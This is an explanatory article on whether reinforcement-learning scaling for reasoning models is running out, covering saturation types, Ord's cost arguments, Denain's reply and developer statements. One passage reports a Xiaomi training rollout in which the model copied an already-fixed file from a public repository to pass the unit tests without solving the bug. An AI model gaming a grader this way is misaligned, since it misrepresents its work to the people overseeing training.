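# Signs that reinforcement learning scaling for reasoning models is running out

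## Reinforcement learning of reasoning models and what saturation would mean

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out many intermediate steps before it gives an answer. OpenAI popularised these models with o1 in late 2024. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 and published an account of how to train such a model. By July 2026 reasoning models had become a standard part of new releases, as Raschka observed in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released that month, came in three sizes, each with five or six settings for how hard the model reasons.

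Much of the progress since o1 has come from reinforcement learning (RL), a form of training by trial and scoring. Developers used very little computation for RL at first, then increased it very quickly. Growth that fast must eventually slow, and outsiders can judge how soon only from what developers release, disclose and buy.

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. The resulting base model has broad knowledge and can produce plausible solutions to many problems, though not reliably. In RL training, the model then attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an update makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. RL compute is the computation used to generate attempts, score them and update the model. Developers usually add some imitation training between pretraining and RL. *Olmo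 3* (2025) describes a fully open model that, after pretraining, was trained on worked examples of reasoning, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with RL.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained a model without imitation to see what RL could do alone. At each step they gave their base model 32 questions, sampled 16 answers to each, and rewarded correct final answers in the required format. Over 10,400 steps, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew steadily longer, with more checking and more changes of approach, although nobody had shown it how to reason at length.

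Inference compute is the computation a finished model uses to answer, and it grows with the length and number of its reasoning attempts. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes using more of it to improve performance, which developers do chiefly through the long chains of reasoning that RL training produces. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at training step 8,200, accuracy and answer length both jumped. A better score after RL training may therefore come from better reasoning, more reasoning, or both, and these effects are hard to separate.

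### One coding task, from prompt to update

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and the start-ups that supply them, define a task as a prompt with a grader. The environment consists of the actions the model can take and the files and programs that determine what those actions do.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, gives an example. Astropy, a software library for astronomers, gave a misleading error message when a user removed a required column from a time series. The model gets a description of the bug and the code from before the repair, in an isolated container where it can read and edit files and run programs. The grader is a set of unit tests, small programs that check how the code behaves. Some fail until the bug is fixed, while others pass from the start and must keep passing.

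The model makes 16 complete attempts at the task, called rollouts. Its choice of each token is partly random, so the rollouts diverge. Suppose that 4 of the 16 pass every test. Those score 1, the other 12 score 0, and the group average is 0.25. The update works with the difference between each rollout's score and that average, known as the advantage:

advantage = score − average score of the group

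Each passing rollout gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. The update then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of passing rollouts more probable and those of failing rollouts less probable, in proportion to the advantage. Guo and colleagues also divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which would make the two values about +1.73 and −0.58. In its basic form, the method gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so it reinforces the wasted steps of a successful attempt along with the good ones, and separates the two only over many rollouts.

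A success earns a larger advantage when it is rarer. If only one of the 16 rollouts had passed, its advantage would have been +0.94. If all had passed or all had failed, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the task. Xiaomi drops such groups from training.

The pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed, here 25%. A related measure, pass@k, is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Training can raise the pass rate without changing pass@k if the model only becomes more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

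A model can pass a grader without solving the task. In one rollout on the Astropy task, the model went to the project's public repository for a newer version of the file, which already contained the fix. Xiaomi blocked the containers' access to such sources and scored confirmed cases as failures, which stayed below 2% of rollouts in its final run. Scores on training tasks can also rise because the model repeats the same tasks, so researchers look for progress on held-out tasks, which they keep out of training.

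One step of Xiaomi's run covered 1,568 tasks with 16 rollouts each, or about 25,000 rollouts averaging 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. For the larger of its two models, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, generating rollouts accounted for 43.8% of the cost, updating the model 43.5% and grading 12.7%. RL training cost $2.6 million in total. During training, the model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-development tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6.

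### Three kinds of saturation

People say RL training has saturated when it no longer improves models as quickly as before. At least three different conditions could cause this slowdown, and it helps to name each one separately.

**Budget saturation** occurs when RL compute can no longer grow faster than total training compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, argued in May 2025 that RL compute can grow faster than the total only while it is a small share of that total. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times the RL compute of o1 and released it four months later, while total training compute at the frontier was growing about fourfold a year. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord likewise attributes the large early increases in RL compute to a very low starting point.

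A rising RL share of training compute is not in itself a sign that RL scaling is running out. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports experiments that divided fixed compute budgets between pretraining and RL in very small models, with 20 million to 680 million parameters. For the smallest model, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. If that pattern holds for models a thousand times larger, which nobody has shown publicly, a sensible developer would raise RL's share as budgets grew even if RL scaling were not running out.

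**Curve saturation**, the strict sense of the word, means that further RL compute yields much less improvement than before. Early results suggested log-linear growth, in which every tenfold increase in compute raises the score by the same amount. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that a sigmoid described their runs better. This S-shaped curve of score against the logarithm of compute levels off at a maximum, called the ceiling. They measured scores on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems.

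Khatri and colleagues' curve describes a fixed model with fixed training data, and its ceiling also depends on the recipe (the training method and its settings). In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from a pass rate of 0.52 to 0.61. More training does not fix a recipe with a low ceiling, according to their conference slides, but a better recipe may raise the ceiling. One flat curve is therefore weak evidence about RL in general.

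A flat success rate may not be evidence of a ceiling. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a field guide to RL runs on one or a few processors, lists it among the common symptoms of a broken run. He recommends first checking whether the model can reach a solution to the task at all.

**Task saturation** is a shortage of suitable tasks. It develops as a model improves, because more groups have every attempt pass, which gives them zero advantage, and they drop out of training. *SCALER* (2026) argues that the supply of useful reward signals often limits RL training more than the update method does. Software that generates endless variants of a problem only partly helps, because the variants share a few templates and learning can level off once the model has mastered those templates. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem with methods that build new environments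 from a model's failures, which become rarer as training goes on.

Researchers have ways to extend the supply of useful training problems. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes one that starts the model from a wrong partial solution, making an easy problem hard again.

### Different causes, different traces

Under budget saturation, RL compute would grow less from one model to the next, and its share of training compute would stop rising. Each tenfold increase in RL compute would still bring the same gain as before.

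Progress can slow sharply with no change in the log-linear curve. Suppose each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 10 points to a benchmark score. A developer that raises RL compute tenfold every four months gains 30 points a year. If growth slows to fourfold a year, which is about 0.6 of a tenfold increase on a log scale, the developer gains only about 6 points a year, even though each tenfold increase still adds 10 points. Slower improvement under budget saturation is therefore not evidence of curve saturation. Reasoning models could also keep improving quickly after compute growth slows if better data and algorithms have produced most of the gains so far, which Epoch AI considers possible.

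If the curve saturates, each tenfold increase in RL compute would bring a smaller gain than the last, even for a developer with spare compute and fresh tasks to train on. Such a developer would have good reason to spend money elsewhere, so RL's share of compute might level off or fall well before it reached any limit. The slowdown may also come late. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) puts the plateau far beyond the compute that most research runs reach, and a sigmoid can look like log-linear growth before it flattens.

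Under task saturation, developers would discard more tasks as too easy and put more effort into writing, buying or generating hard ones. On a chart of scores, task saturation can look just like curve saturation, because a model that has exhausted its tasks stops improving. The two differ in how they respond to new tasks, which restart progress if tasks were the constraint but do little if the recipe or the base model was.

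The three also have different implications for the runway, meaning how much further developers can scale RL training before saturation or cost stops them. Under budget saturation, developers can extend the runway with more money or more efficient training. A ceiling that persisted across changes to the recipe, base model and tasks would be far more serious, and no single training run could show that such a ceiling exists.

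### What makes a sign informative

A leading indicator of saturation must appear before capability gains slow. A year of flat benchmark scores doesn't qualify, because it is the slowdown itself. The indicator must also be more likely to appear if saturation is near than if it is not. People writing about AI often overlook this second condition and treat any sign consistent with saturation as evidence for it.

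How much a sign raises the probability that saturation is near depends partly on how often the sign appears when saturation is not near. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer initially puts that probability at 20%. Out of 100 such cases, 20 would be near saturation and 80 would not. A sign that appears in 80% of the cases near saturation and 60% of the others would appear in 16 of the 20 and 48 of the 80. Since only 16 of those 64 cases are near saturation, seeing the sign raises the probability only to 25%. If the sign instead appeared in only 10% of the other cases, it would appear in 8 of the 80, and seeing it would raise the probability to 67%.

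Both signs catch saturation equally often. The whole difference comes from how often they raise a false alarm. Bayes' rule puts this compactly:

odds after the sign = odds before × (chance of the sign if saturation is near ÷ chance of it if not)

The odds before are 1 to 4. The weak sign multiplies them by 1.33 and the strong one by 8.

Weak signs also add up slowly. Four independent signs, each with a factor of 1.33, would raise the probability from 20% to about 44%. But real signs are seldom independent. A shortage of processors, for instance, could both delay releases and hold down RL compute, so counting both signs would count one cause twice.

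Four publicly visible signs are candidates:

- The benchmark gain for each disclosed increase in RL compute would shrink under curve saturation.
- The ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute would show how much room is left before budget saturation.
- Longer gaps between releases, or a shift of spending towards other ways of improving models, could follow from any of the three kinds.
- A surge in purchases of training environments could mean that tasks are running short, and a cut could mean that new ones no longer pay.

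Developers publish few of the figures needed to interpret signs of saturation. In May 2025, Epoch AI called public information on the compute behind reasoning models "sparse". Even the tenfold increase in compute from o1 to o3 is based on a chart from an OpenAI livestream, and the presenters did not say what its compute axis measured. Outside estimates can be far off. Epoch AI's newsletter had estimated the cost of DeepSeek-R1's RL training at about $1 million, but the supplement to the DeepSeek-R1 paper later gave $294,000 for the entire project from base model to finished product, assuming a rental price of $2 per processor-hour. A later Epoch AI article, *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, still describes the data on RL scaling as "thin". It adds that RL training has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3, so a given amount of RL compute may now achieve more than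 it did then.

Xiaomi's report is unusual in giving a dollar cost and a chart of score against spending. Even so, the dollar figure may leave out much of the total cost. Experiments to find out which tasks, graders and settings work come before the final training run that produces the released model, and they may cost far more than that run.

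## The case that the cheap gains are nearly used up

The main argument that RL has little room left to scale is about the training budget. Its proponents accept that more RL compute still improves models, but they argue that the gains so far were cheap only because RL started with almost no compute, and that the next increases will multiply the total cost of training.

### A growth rate that could not last

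Josh You made the timing argument for Epoch AI in May 2025. RL compute grew tenfold in the four months between o1 and o3. At that pace, it would grow a thousandfold in a year, while total training compute grows about fourfold. In its written announcement of o3, OpenAI (2025) also reported "an additional order of magnitude" in both training compute and reasoning at inference.

How long the fast phase could last depended on how far RL compute lagged behind the largest training runs, which used more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). OpenAI had not disclosed o1's RL compute, so Josh You used DeepSeek-R1, a model with similar scores, as a stand-in. A colleague had estimated R1's RL training at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which leaves a gap of about 170-fold. If RL compute grows a thousandfold a year and the largest runs grow fourfold, the gap shrinks by a factor of 250 a year, and RL catches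 up in about 11 months. A thousandfold gap would take 15 months. DeepSeek's later cost figures suggest that the R1 estimate was several times too high, but at these growth rates a fourfold error adds only about three months.

He also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in January 2025 that raising RL spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Amodei added that companies were working to raise it to hundreds of millions and then billions. Spending would have to grow tenfold three times to go from $1 million to $1 billion, which would take a year at OpenAI's pace.

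Josh You thought o3 was very likely not at a ceiling. He expected that the next few increases in compute might bring rapid improvement, after which progress in reasoning models might slow. He also thought RL could stall sooner if there were too few varied problems, if training on mathematics and coding transferred poorly to other subjects, or if each final training run kept requiring costly experiments beforehand.

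### What OpenAI's charts imply about the price of a gain

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord asked how much each increase in RL compute improves a model. To separate the effects of better reasoning and longer reasoning, he compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with Claude Sonnet 3.6, from which Anthropic probably derived it. At equal length, the reasoning model did only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from chains of thought about 30 times as long. Unlike RL training, which a developer pays for once, longer reasoning adds a cost every time someone uses the model.

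Ord compared the returns using two charts from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1. The charts plot o1's accuracy on AIME, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. In both, compute is on a logarithmic axis covering a hundredfold range, and the points lie close to a straight line. Over that range, accuracy rose from about 33% to about 66% with RL compute and from about 20% to about 80% with inference compute.

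On a straight line of this kind, the gain depends on the number of tenfold steps:

gain in score = points per tenfold step × log₁₀(increase in compute)

Inference compute gained 60 points in two steps, or 30 per step. RL compute gained 33 points in two steps, or about 16 per step, which Ord treated as half as much. RL therefore needs twice as many tenfold steps for the same gain, and doubling the number of steps squares the increase in compute:

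increase in RL compute = (increase in inference compute)²

A 10,000-fold increase in RL compute gives the same gain as a hundredfold increase in inference compute. A tenfold increase in RL compute gives the same gain as about a threefold increase in inference compute, since the square root of 10 is about 3.2.

The 10,000-fold estimate is sensitive to small errors in reading the chart. If RL gains exactly 33 points per hundredfold increase in compute, it would need about 4,300 times the compute to gain 60 points. Both multiples are far above 100, so the comparison still holds, but 10,000 is a rounded figure for a value between a few thousand and 10,000.

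Ord checked the relationship against AIME scores in OpenAI's launch video for o3. Accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL compute, three for o1 and one more for o3. That is an average of 15.5 points per increase, close to the slope of the first chart. He also compared o1 and o3 at different answer lengths. If ten times the RL compute gives the same gain as three times the inference compute, o3 should match o1 with about a third of the tokens, and it did.

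The third check compared o3 with GPT-5 on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. Ord noted that this would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute. But he inferred that increase from the pattern he was checking, so the comparison shows only that GPT-5 is consistent with the pattern. He had no training curves for other developers, but argued that their models were about as good as OpenAI's, so none of those developers could be getting much better returns.

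The evidence on inference scaling is broader. Scores for Sonnet 3.7 on another version of AIME, and for several families of OpenAI models on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1, also rose at about the rate at which 100 times the inference compute raises a score from 20% to 80%. Ord acknowledged that scores level off sooner or improve more slowly for some combinations of model and benchmark.

Ord compared RL with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more compute than the one before. Two earlier studies suggested that matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in training compute takes about a thousandfold increase in inference compute. Ord squared that figure to estimate that one such step would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. Starting from Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 processors, he calculated that this would mean replacing every processor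 with five data centres as large as the original, then running them on five years of the world's electricity.

This number is much less certain than the comparison with inference, because it combines two rough exchange rates and a small error in the exponent changes the result a lot. If RL's slope were two-thirds of the slope for inference, rather than half, the same reasoning would give about 30,000 instead of a million.

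### When a tenfold increase stops being cheap

Poor returns from scaling RL matter little while scaling it costs almost nothing. The early gains were also large. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, although their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, was roughly the same. He attributes much of the difference to RL.

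Ord sets pretraining compute at 1 and adds RL compute to it. In his illustration, RL brought the total to 1.01 for o1 and 1.1 for o3, so using ten times as much RL compute raised the total by about 9%. The table continues the series.

| RL compute before and after, relative to pretraining | Total training compute | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 → 0.1 | 1.01 → 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 → 1 | 1.1 → 2 | 1.8 times |
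| 1 → 10 | 2 → 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 → 100 | 11 → 101 | 9.2 times |

If the curve stays log-linear, every row brings the same improvement, but the cost of that improvement rises sharply around the point where RL compute equals pretraining compute. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025, and Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind. He estimated that developers had already increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply that total by a million.

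Once a developer spends as much on RL as on pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total training cost to 5.5 times its current level. By Ord's exchange rate, the same gain would take three times as many reasoning tokens, which triples the cost of running the model. The RL option adds 4.5 times the current training cost and the token option adds twice the current running cost, so RL is cheaper for any developer that spends more than 2.25 times as much on running the model as on training it. Ord says that frontier developers already spend more on running models than on training them, so the largest might well pay for this increase. A second tenfold increase would need ten times as much spending on use to justify it. On Ord's numbers, scaling RL could remain worthwhile for one tenfold increase after RL spending matches pretraining spending, but probably not for several.

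### How little information a pass or fail carries

Ord had offered a theoretical reason for poor returns in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay published by AIGI, an AI governance institute at Oxford. In pretraining, a model can learn something from every token it predicts. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 16 bits. A partly trained model can already predict much of that, which leaves about 3 bits per token to learn for most of pretraining.

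In RL training with a pass-or-fail grader, the model gets at most one bit of information per rollout. It gets the full bit only when it passes half the time, because a more predictable result carries less information. With rollouts of 10,000 tokens, typical of early reasoning models, that is less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person more than an hour, Ord guessed that a rollout would use a million tokens, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. In the Astropy example, a pass rate of 25% would yield 0.81 bits per rollout. At about 130,000 tokens, near the average in Xiaomi's run, that is six millionths of a bit per token, roughly 500,000 times less than in pretraining.

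These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warned against reading too much into them. A grader that gives partial credit can supply more than one bit. Bits also differ in value, and learning whether a program works is generally more useful than learning the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

The information argument can explain some of the poor scaling in OpenAI's charts, but only where rollouts keep getting longer during training. If RL always needed 10,000 times more compute than pretraining to learn the same amount, its curve would sit further to the right on a logarithmic chart but climb just as steeply. The slope falls only if the disadvantage grows during training. This can happen when rollouts get longer, and DeepSeek-R1's answers did lengthen as it trained. Suppose that length grows in proportion to the number of training steps. Compute then grows with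 the square of the steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. A score that rises with the logarithm of the steps would climb half as fast on the chart as it would with rollouts of constant length.

Ord drew a different conclusion from it. He suspects that RL makes models much better in the areas a developer trains and much less so elsewhere, whereas pretraining on all kinds of text improved them at thousands of things that developers hadn't targeted. If so, benchmark scores could keep rising while progress on everything else slowed.

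### Denain's reply

Jean-Stanislas Denain replied to Ord for Epoch AI in February 2026, and Ord commented on a draft of the reply. Denain conceded that when a model can already solve a task with enough inference compute, adding more inference is often more efficient than adding RL. He said RL also lets models do tasks that no amount of inference would have unlocked before, but conceded that it does this largely by making longer outputs productive, so users still pay for the length. He thought Ord might have underestimated the gains from inference, because the comparison mostly leaves out methods such as sampling many answers and picking the best. In OpenAI's own tests, o1 scored 74% on the 2024 AIME with one answer per problem and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 answers.

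He first objected that Ord had read slopes from a handful of points on charts without numbers on the compute axis, and that outsiders don't know the details that often change such trends. OpenAI later published a version marked with relative amounts of compute, which confirmed the hundredfold range and partly weakens the complaint about the axis. But the absolute amounts are still missing, and the curves all come from one company and one mathematics contest.

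Denain's more important objection was that better methods can steepen the curve. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, an improved recipe had more than twice the slope of an older standard method, though at far smaller scales than o1 or o3. OpenAI had little reason to economise when RL was a small part of the cost. Since then, Denain argued, developers have probably improved their algorithms and, above all, the quality and variety of their tasks. They have also put much of their effort into extending RL to new subjects instead of pushing it to its limit in mathematics and coding.

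If RL's slope doubled and the slope for inference stayed the same, a hundredfold increase in inference would be worth a hundredfold increase in RL, not the 10,000-fold increase implied by Ord's exchange rate. The table of costs would not change. Once RL compute equals pre-training compute, using ten times as much RL compute raises the total training cost 5.5 times, regardless of how much performance improves. Denain's objection therefore doesn't affect when further RL scaling becomes expensive, but it weakens the claim that little progress can follow.

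He also disputed how long users would bear the cost of longer reasoning. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold over those eight months. Denain roughly estimates that, in general, the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

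Denain named several limits to this trend. Very small models may never work well as general agents, and models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle. Such models also do unusually well on benchmarks, so the measured savings may be too large. Falling prices also don't make the newest capabilities cheaper when they first appear. But they do affect how much further RL can scale, because a model generates its rollouts by inference, so cheaper tokens let a developer buy more RL training for the same money.

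### Ord's later forecast and the record of 2026

Ord's estimate of how much further RL can scale cheaply has grown. In the October 2025 version of *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he expected one more tenfold increase before cheap scaling ended. A month later, he wrote of a further increase of 10 or 100 times.

In February 2026 Ord answered questions in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026). He estimated that RL compute could grow about tenfold before it equalled pretraining compute. He allowed for another tenfold increase after that, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4.5 with ten times more compute than its predecessor. He expected a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+", and he expected compute scaling to help AI progress about half as much overall as it had since 2020. He didn't address Denain's point about steeper slopes in the thread, but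 he acknowledged that engineering could improve and that new kinds of scaling might replace the present ones.

The slight slowdown he expected in 2026 did not appear at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment by the evaluator METR, which found capabilities there advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI doing research probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

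In November 2026, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggested another cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments. OpenAI's rate of progress on a broad capability index roughly doubled when reasoning models arrived in 2024, then stayed steady. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025, and the blogger asks whether Anthropic simply started large-scale RL later. If so, part of the industry was still collecting its cheap gains in 2026, and Ord's date for the slowdown could still be right. If METR's explanation is correct, faster research may make up for more expensive compute.

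One premise of Ord's 2025 argument, that pretraining had stalled, is now out of date. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's measurements of how well its models predict unseen data in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the figures for METR. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5 and a fixed set of data from OpenAI's own code. Since early 2026, the loss has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025. If larger pretraining runs are the cause, RL compute has more room to grow before it equals pretraining compute. If better methods are the cause, the base models improve but the compute calculations don't change.

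### What the short-runway view predicts for each sign

Ord assumes a log-linear curve, so each tenfold increase in RL compute should raise benchmark scores by the same amount. If the gains shrink instead, that would suggest the curve is saturating, which is a worse problem than the one Josh You and Ord describe. Growing gains would support Denain.

The slowdown should appear first in the ratio of RL to pretraining compute, which should rise quickly and then level off. Josh You's forecast put the leveling off around the middle of 2026, and Ord's remarks put it somewhat later. Neither gives a firm level for the plateau. Ord has suggested that a balanced developer might spend three times as much on pretraining as on RL, but he also sees room for RL to grow to ten times the size of earlier pretraining runs. A ratio that kept climbing at the old pace well past equality would count against the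 view that the easy gains are nearly used up.

If the easy gains from RL are nearly used up, releases that depend on a large increase in RL compute should become less frequent or bring smaller improvements. Spending should also move towards inference and back towards pretraining, a shift Ord expected in February 2026. OpenAI's faster pretraining progress fits this, but better pretraining methods alone could also explain it.

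If the cheap gains are nearly used up, purchases of training environments should increase, at least at first. As compute becomes expensive, better tasks become a relatively cheap way to get more from each rollout, and if RL skills transfer as poorly as Ord suspects, developers will need separate environments for each kind of work. Denain's more optimistic account also depends on better and more varied tasks, so a surge in purchases does little to show which view is right.

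## The case that gains will continue

Those who are optimistic about RL expect steady gains to continue after the easy ones run out, because better models are worth paying for and better methods get more improvement from the same compute. They accept that RL compute started from almost nothing and can't keep growing tenfold every few months.

### Amodei's "crossover point"

In January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that every company was still spending little on RL. He described a "crossover point" at which a powerful new method is early on its scaling curve and can make big gains quickly. In his view, this was how DeepSeek had caught up with o1, because several companies can afford a huge gain that costs about $1 million. He expected this phase to end as they all moved up the curve.

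Amodei did expect progress to continue after that phase. As an illustration, he supposed that a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. This curve is log-linear, like Ord's, but Amodei stressed that another tenfold increase in spending might make the difference between an undergraduate's skill and a PhD's. He also guessed that better methods cut the cost of a given result about fourfold a year, and said that companies spend the savings on training better models.

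These savings would soften the slowdown once RL compute can grow no faster than total training compute. In the earlier example, fourfold annual growth in compute added about 6 points a year. If methods also improve fourfold each year, effective compute grows 16-fold, or about 1.2 tenfold steps, which adds about 12 points a year. That is still far below the 30 points a year of the fast phase. Even this estimate may be too high, because Amodei's guess was about AI training in general and may partly reflect cheaper hardware, which the growth in compute already includes.

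### What developers said about RL in 2026

Amodei returned to the subject on 13 February 2026 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. SmarterX's *Anthropic's CEO Says We're Near "the End of the Exponential"* explains that the interview's title refers to AI approaching the top of the human range, not to a slowdown. Patel pointed out that RL has no publicly known scaling law, whereas pretraining had public trends across many orders of magnitude. Amodei replied that other companies had published log-linear gains on mathematics contests and that Anthropic saw the same on "a wide variety of RL tasks".

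Amodei also expects RL skills to transfer, which Ord doubts. He recalled that GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of text and did poorly on other kinds, and that generalisation began only when GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the internet. He thinks RL is following the same path, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. Patel asked why companies pay for environments that teach a model to use particular programs if models will soon learn on the job. Amodei answered that Anthropic builds environments for variety, not to cover every skill. He had a little doubt about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He said Anthropic already sees substantial transfer from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones, but he gave no figures.

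Anthropic's finances support Amodei's view that developers can afford more scaling. Its revenue grew from about $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. A company growing at that rate could pay for a tenfold increase in training every year, though he guessed that growth would slow somewhat during 2026.

On 9 April 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he expected RL to do for medicine, law and finance what it had done for mathematics and code. He reported "very encouraging signs" in more general subjects, according to The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. He thinks that long tasks and hard-to-grade tasks pose much the same problem. In a year-long mathematics project, a grader can check the final result, but it is unclear what to do on the first day. A model that could judge partial progress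 would do better at both kinds of task. Pachocki also said that OpenAI sets aside a large block of compute for the methods it considers most scalable, but he did not give RL's share. He added that models would manage longer tasks even without much more RL, because pretraining makes them more consistent. Progress on long tasks therefore does not prove that RL is producing the gains.

His colleague Yann Dubois, who co-leads a team that turns base models into finished products, spoke shortly after the release of GPT-5.5. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, he attributed part of the recent progress to taking RL methods built for tasks with known answers and applying them to messy, everyday work. He also described two obstacles: sampling many attempts is extremely expensive, and, as Ord had argued, a long rollout gives the model very little information per token.

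Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google DeepMind's Gemini models, expressed a similarly mixed view in May 2026. The episode notes for Unsupervised Learning's *Gemini Co-Lead on World Models, RL's Next Domains & Continual Learning* list a chapter called "Post-Training RL is Greenfield", meaning largely undeveloped ground. But according to the notes, he also thinks language models are short of data in a way that game-playing systems never were, which would make tasks the real limit.

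In a September conversation, three researchers at smaller companies tried to explain why RL had worked better than most of the industry expected a year earlier. Patel (2026) subtitled it "We're nowhere near the ceiling" in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, and 张 summarised it for a Chinese financial news site in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"). Beren Millidge of Zyphra argued that imitation training makes a model match every token of an example, including many that don't matter, while RL passes on only whether the answer was right. Ord sees that single bit as a severe limit, but Millidge considers it an advantage because almost none of the signal is noise.

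Charlie O'Neill of Baseten suggested that progress on any one task is abrupt, with the pass rate jumping from perhaps 0.5% to 90%, and that averaging over dozens of tasks makes it look smooth. If he is right, steady gains in the average depend on a steady supply of tasks that the model is just about to master.

Millidge also said that continuing to train the same base model will eventually saturate it, which is why companies keep training new ones. He is optimistic about a repeated cycle of new base models and further RL.

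### Meta's curves for Muse Spark

The most detailed public evidence for this view from a large American developer in 2026 came from Meta. On 8 April it released Muse Spark, its first model after a nine-month rebuild of its pretraining methods. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that pass@1 (the average pass rate) and pass@16 both grew log-linearly with the number of RL training steps on the training tasks. Accuracy also rose smoothly on held-out tasks.

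Pass@16 matters because a rising pass rate alone could mean that RL was only making known solutions more reliable. Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of attempts at each of 50 tasks and never solves another 50. If the attempts are independent, the chance of solving a task at least once in 16 attempts is:

pass@16 = 1 − (1 − pass rate)¹⁶

Suppose a model solves each of 50 tasks 10% of the time and never solves another 50. Given 16 attempts, it has an 81% chance of solving each of the first 50 at least once. Over all 100 tasks, its pass@1 is therefore 5% and its pass@16 is 41%. If training raises the success rate on the first 50 tasks to 90% and doesn't help with the others, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@16 reaches its limit of 50%. Perfect reliability on those tasks would then add only 5 points to pass@1 and leave pass@16 unchanged. Any further gains would have to come from tasks the model had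 never solved.

Meta concludes that RL made the model more reliable without narrowing the variety of its reasoning. Meta's curves are therefore stronger evidence that gains will continue than a rise in pass@1 alone would be.

The curves don't show that RL created new abilities. If a model solves a task once in 1,000 attempts, its pass@16 on that task is 1.6%. Raising the pass rate to 10% lifts pass@16 to 81%, although the model could already solve the task occasionally. To tell whether an ability was new, Meta would have to give the model thousands of attempts at each task before RL, and its announcement describes no such test. Dubois called the question hard to answer scientifically, since one could argue that every ability is already latent after pretraining. He still credits RL with making models check and improve their own answers. Even if RL only makes very rare solutions common, there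 could be many more of them to find.

The pass@16 result also covers only training tasks, where repeated practice could have raised the score. Meta reports accuracy but not pass@16 for held-out tasks, and doesn't say how closely those tasks resemble the training tasks.

Counting steps doesn't show how much compute the run used. If every step used the same amount, plotting the curve against compute instead of steps would shift it sideways without changing its slope. But the compute per step probably varied, because the length of the model's answers did too. Meta penalised long reasoning during training, and on some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further by lengthening its answers again. The shorter phase is evidence against the idea that RL helps only by making models think longer.

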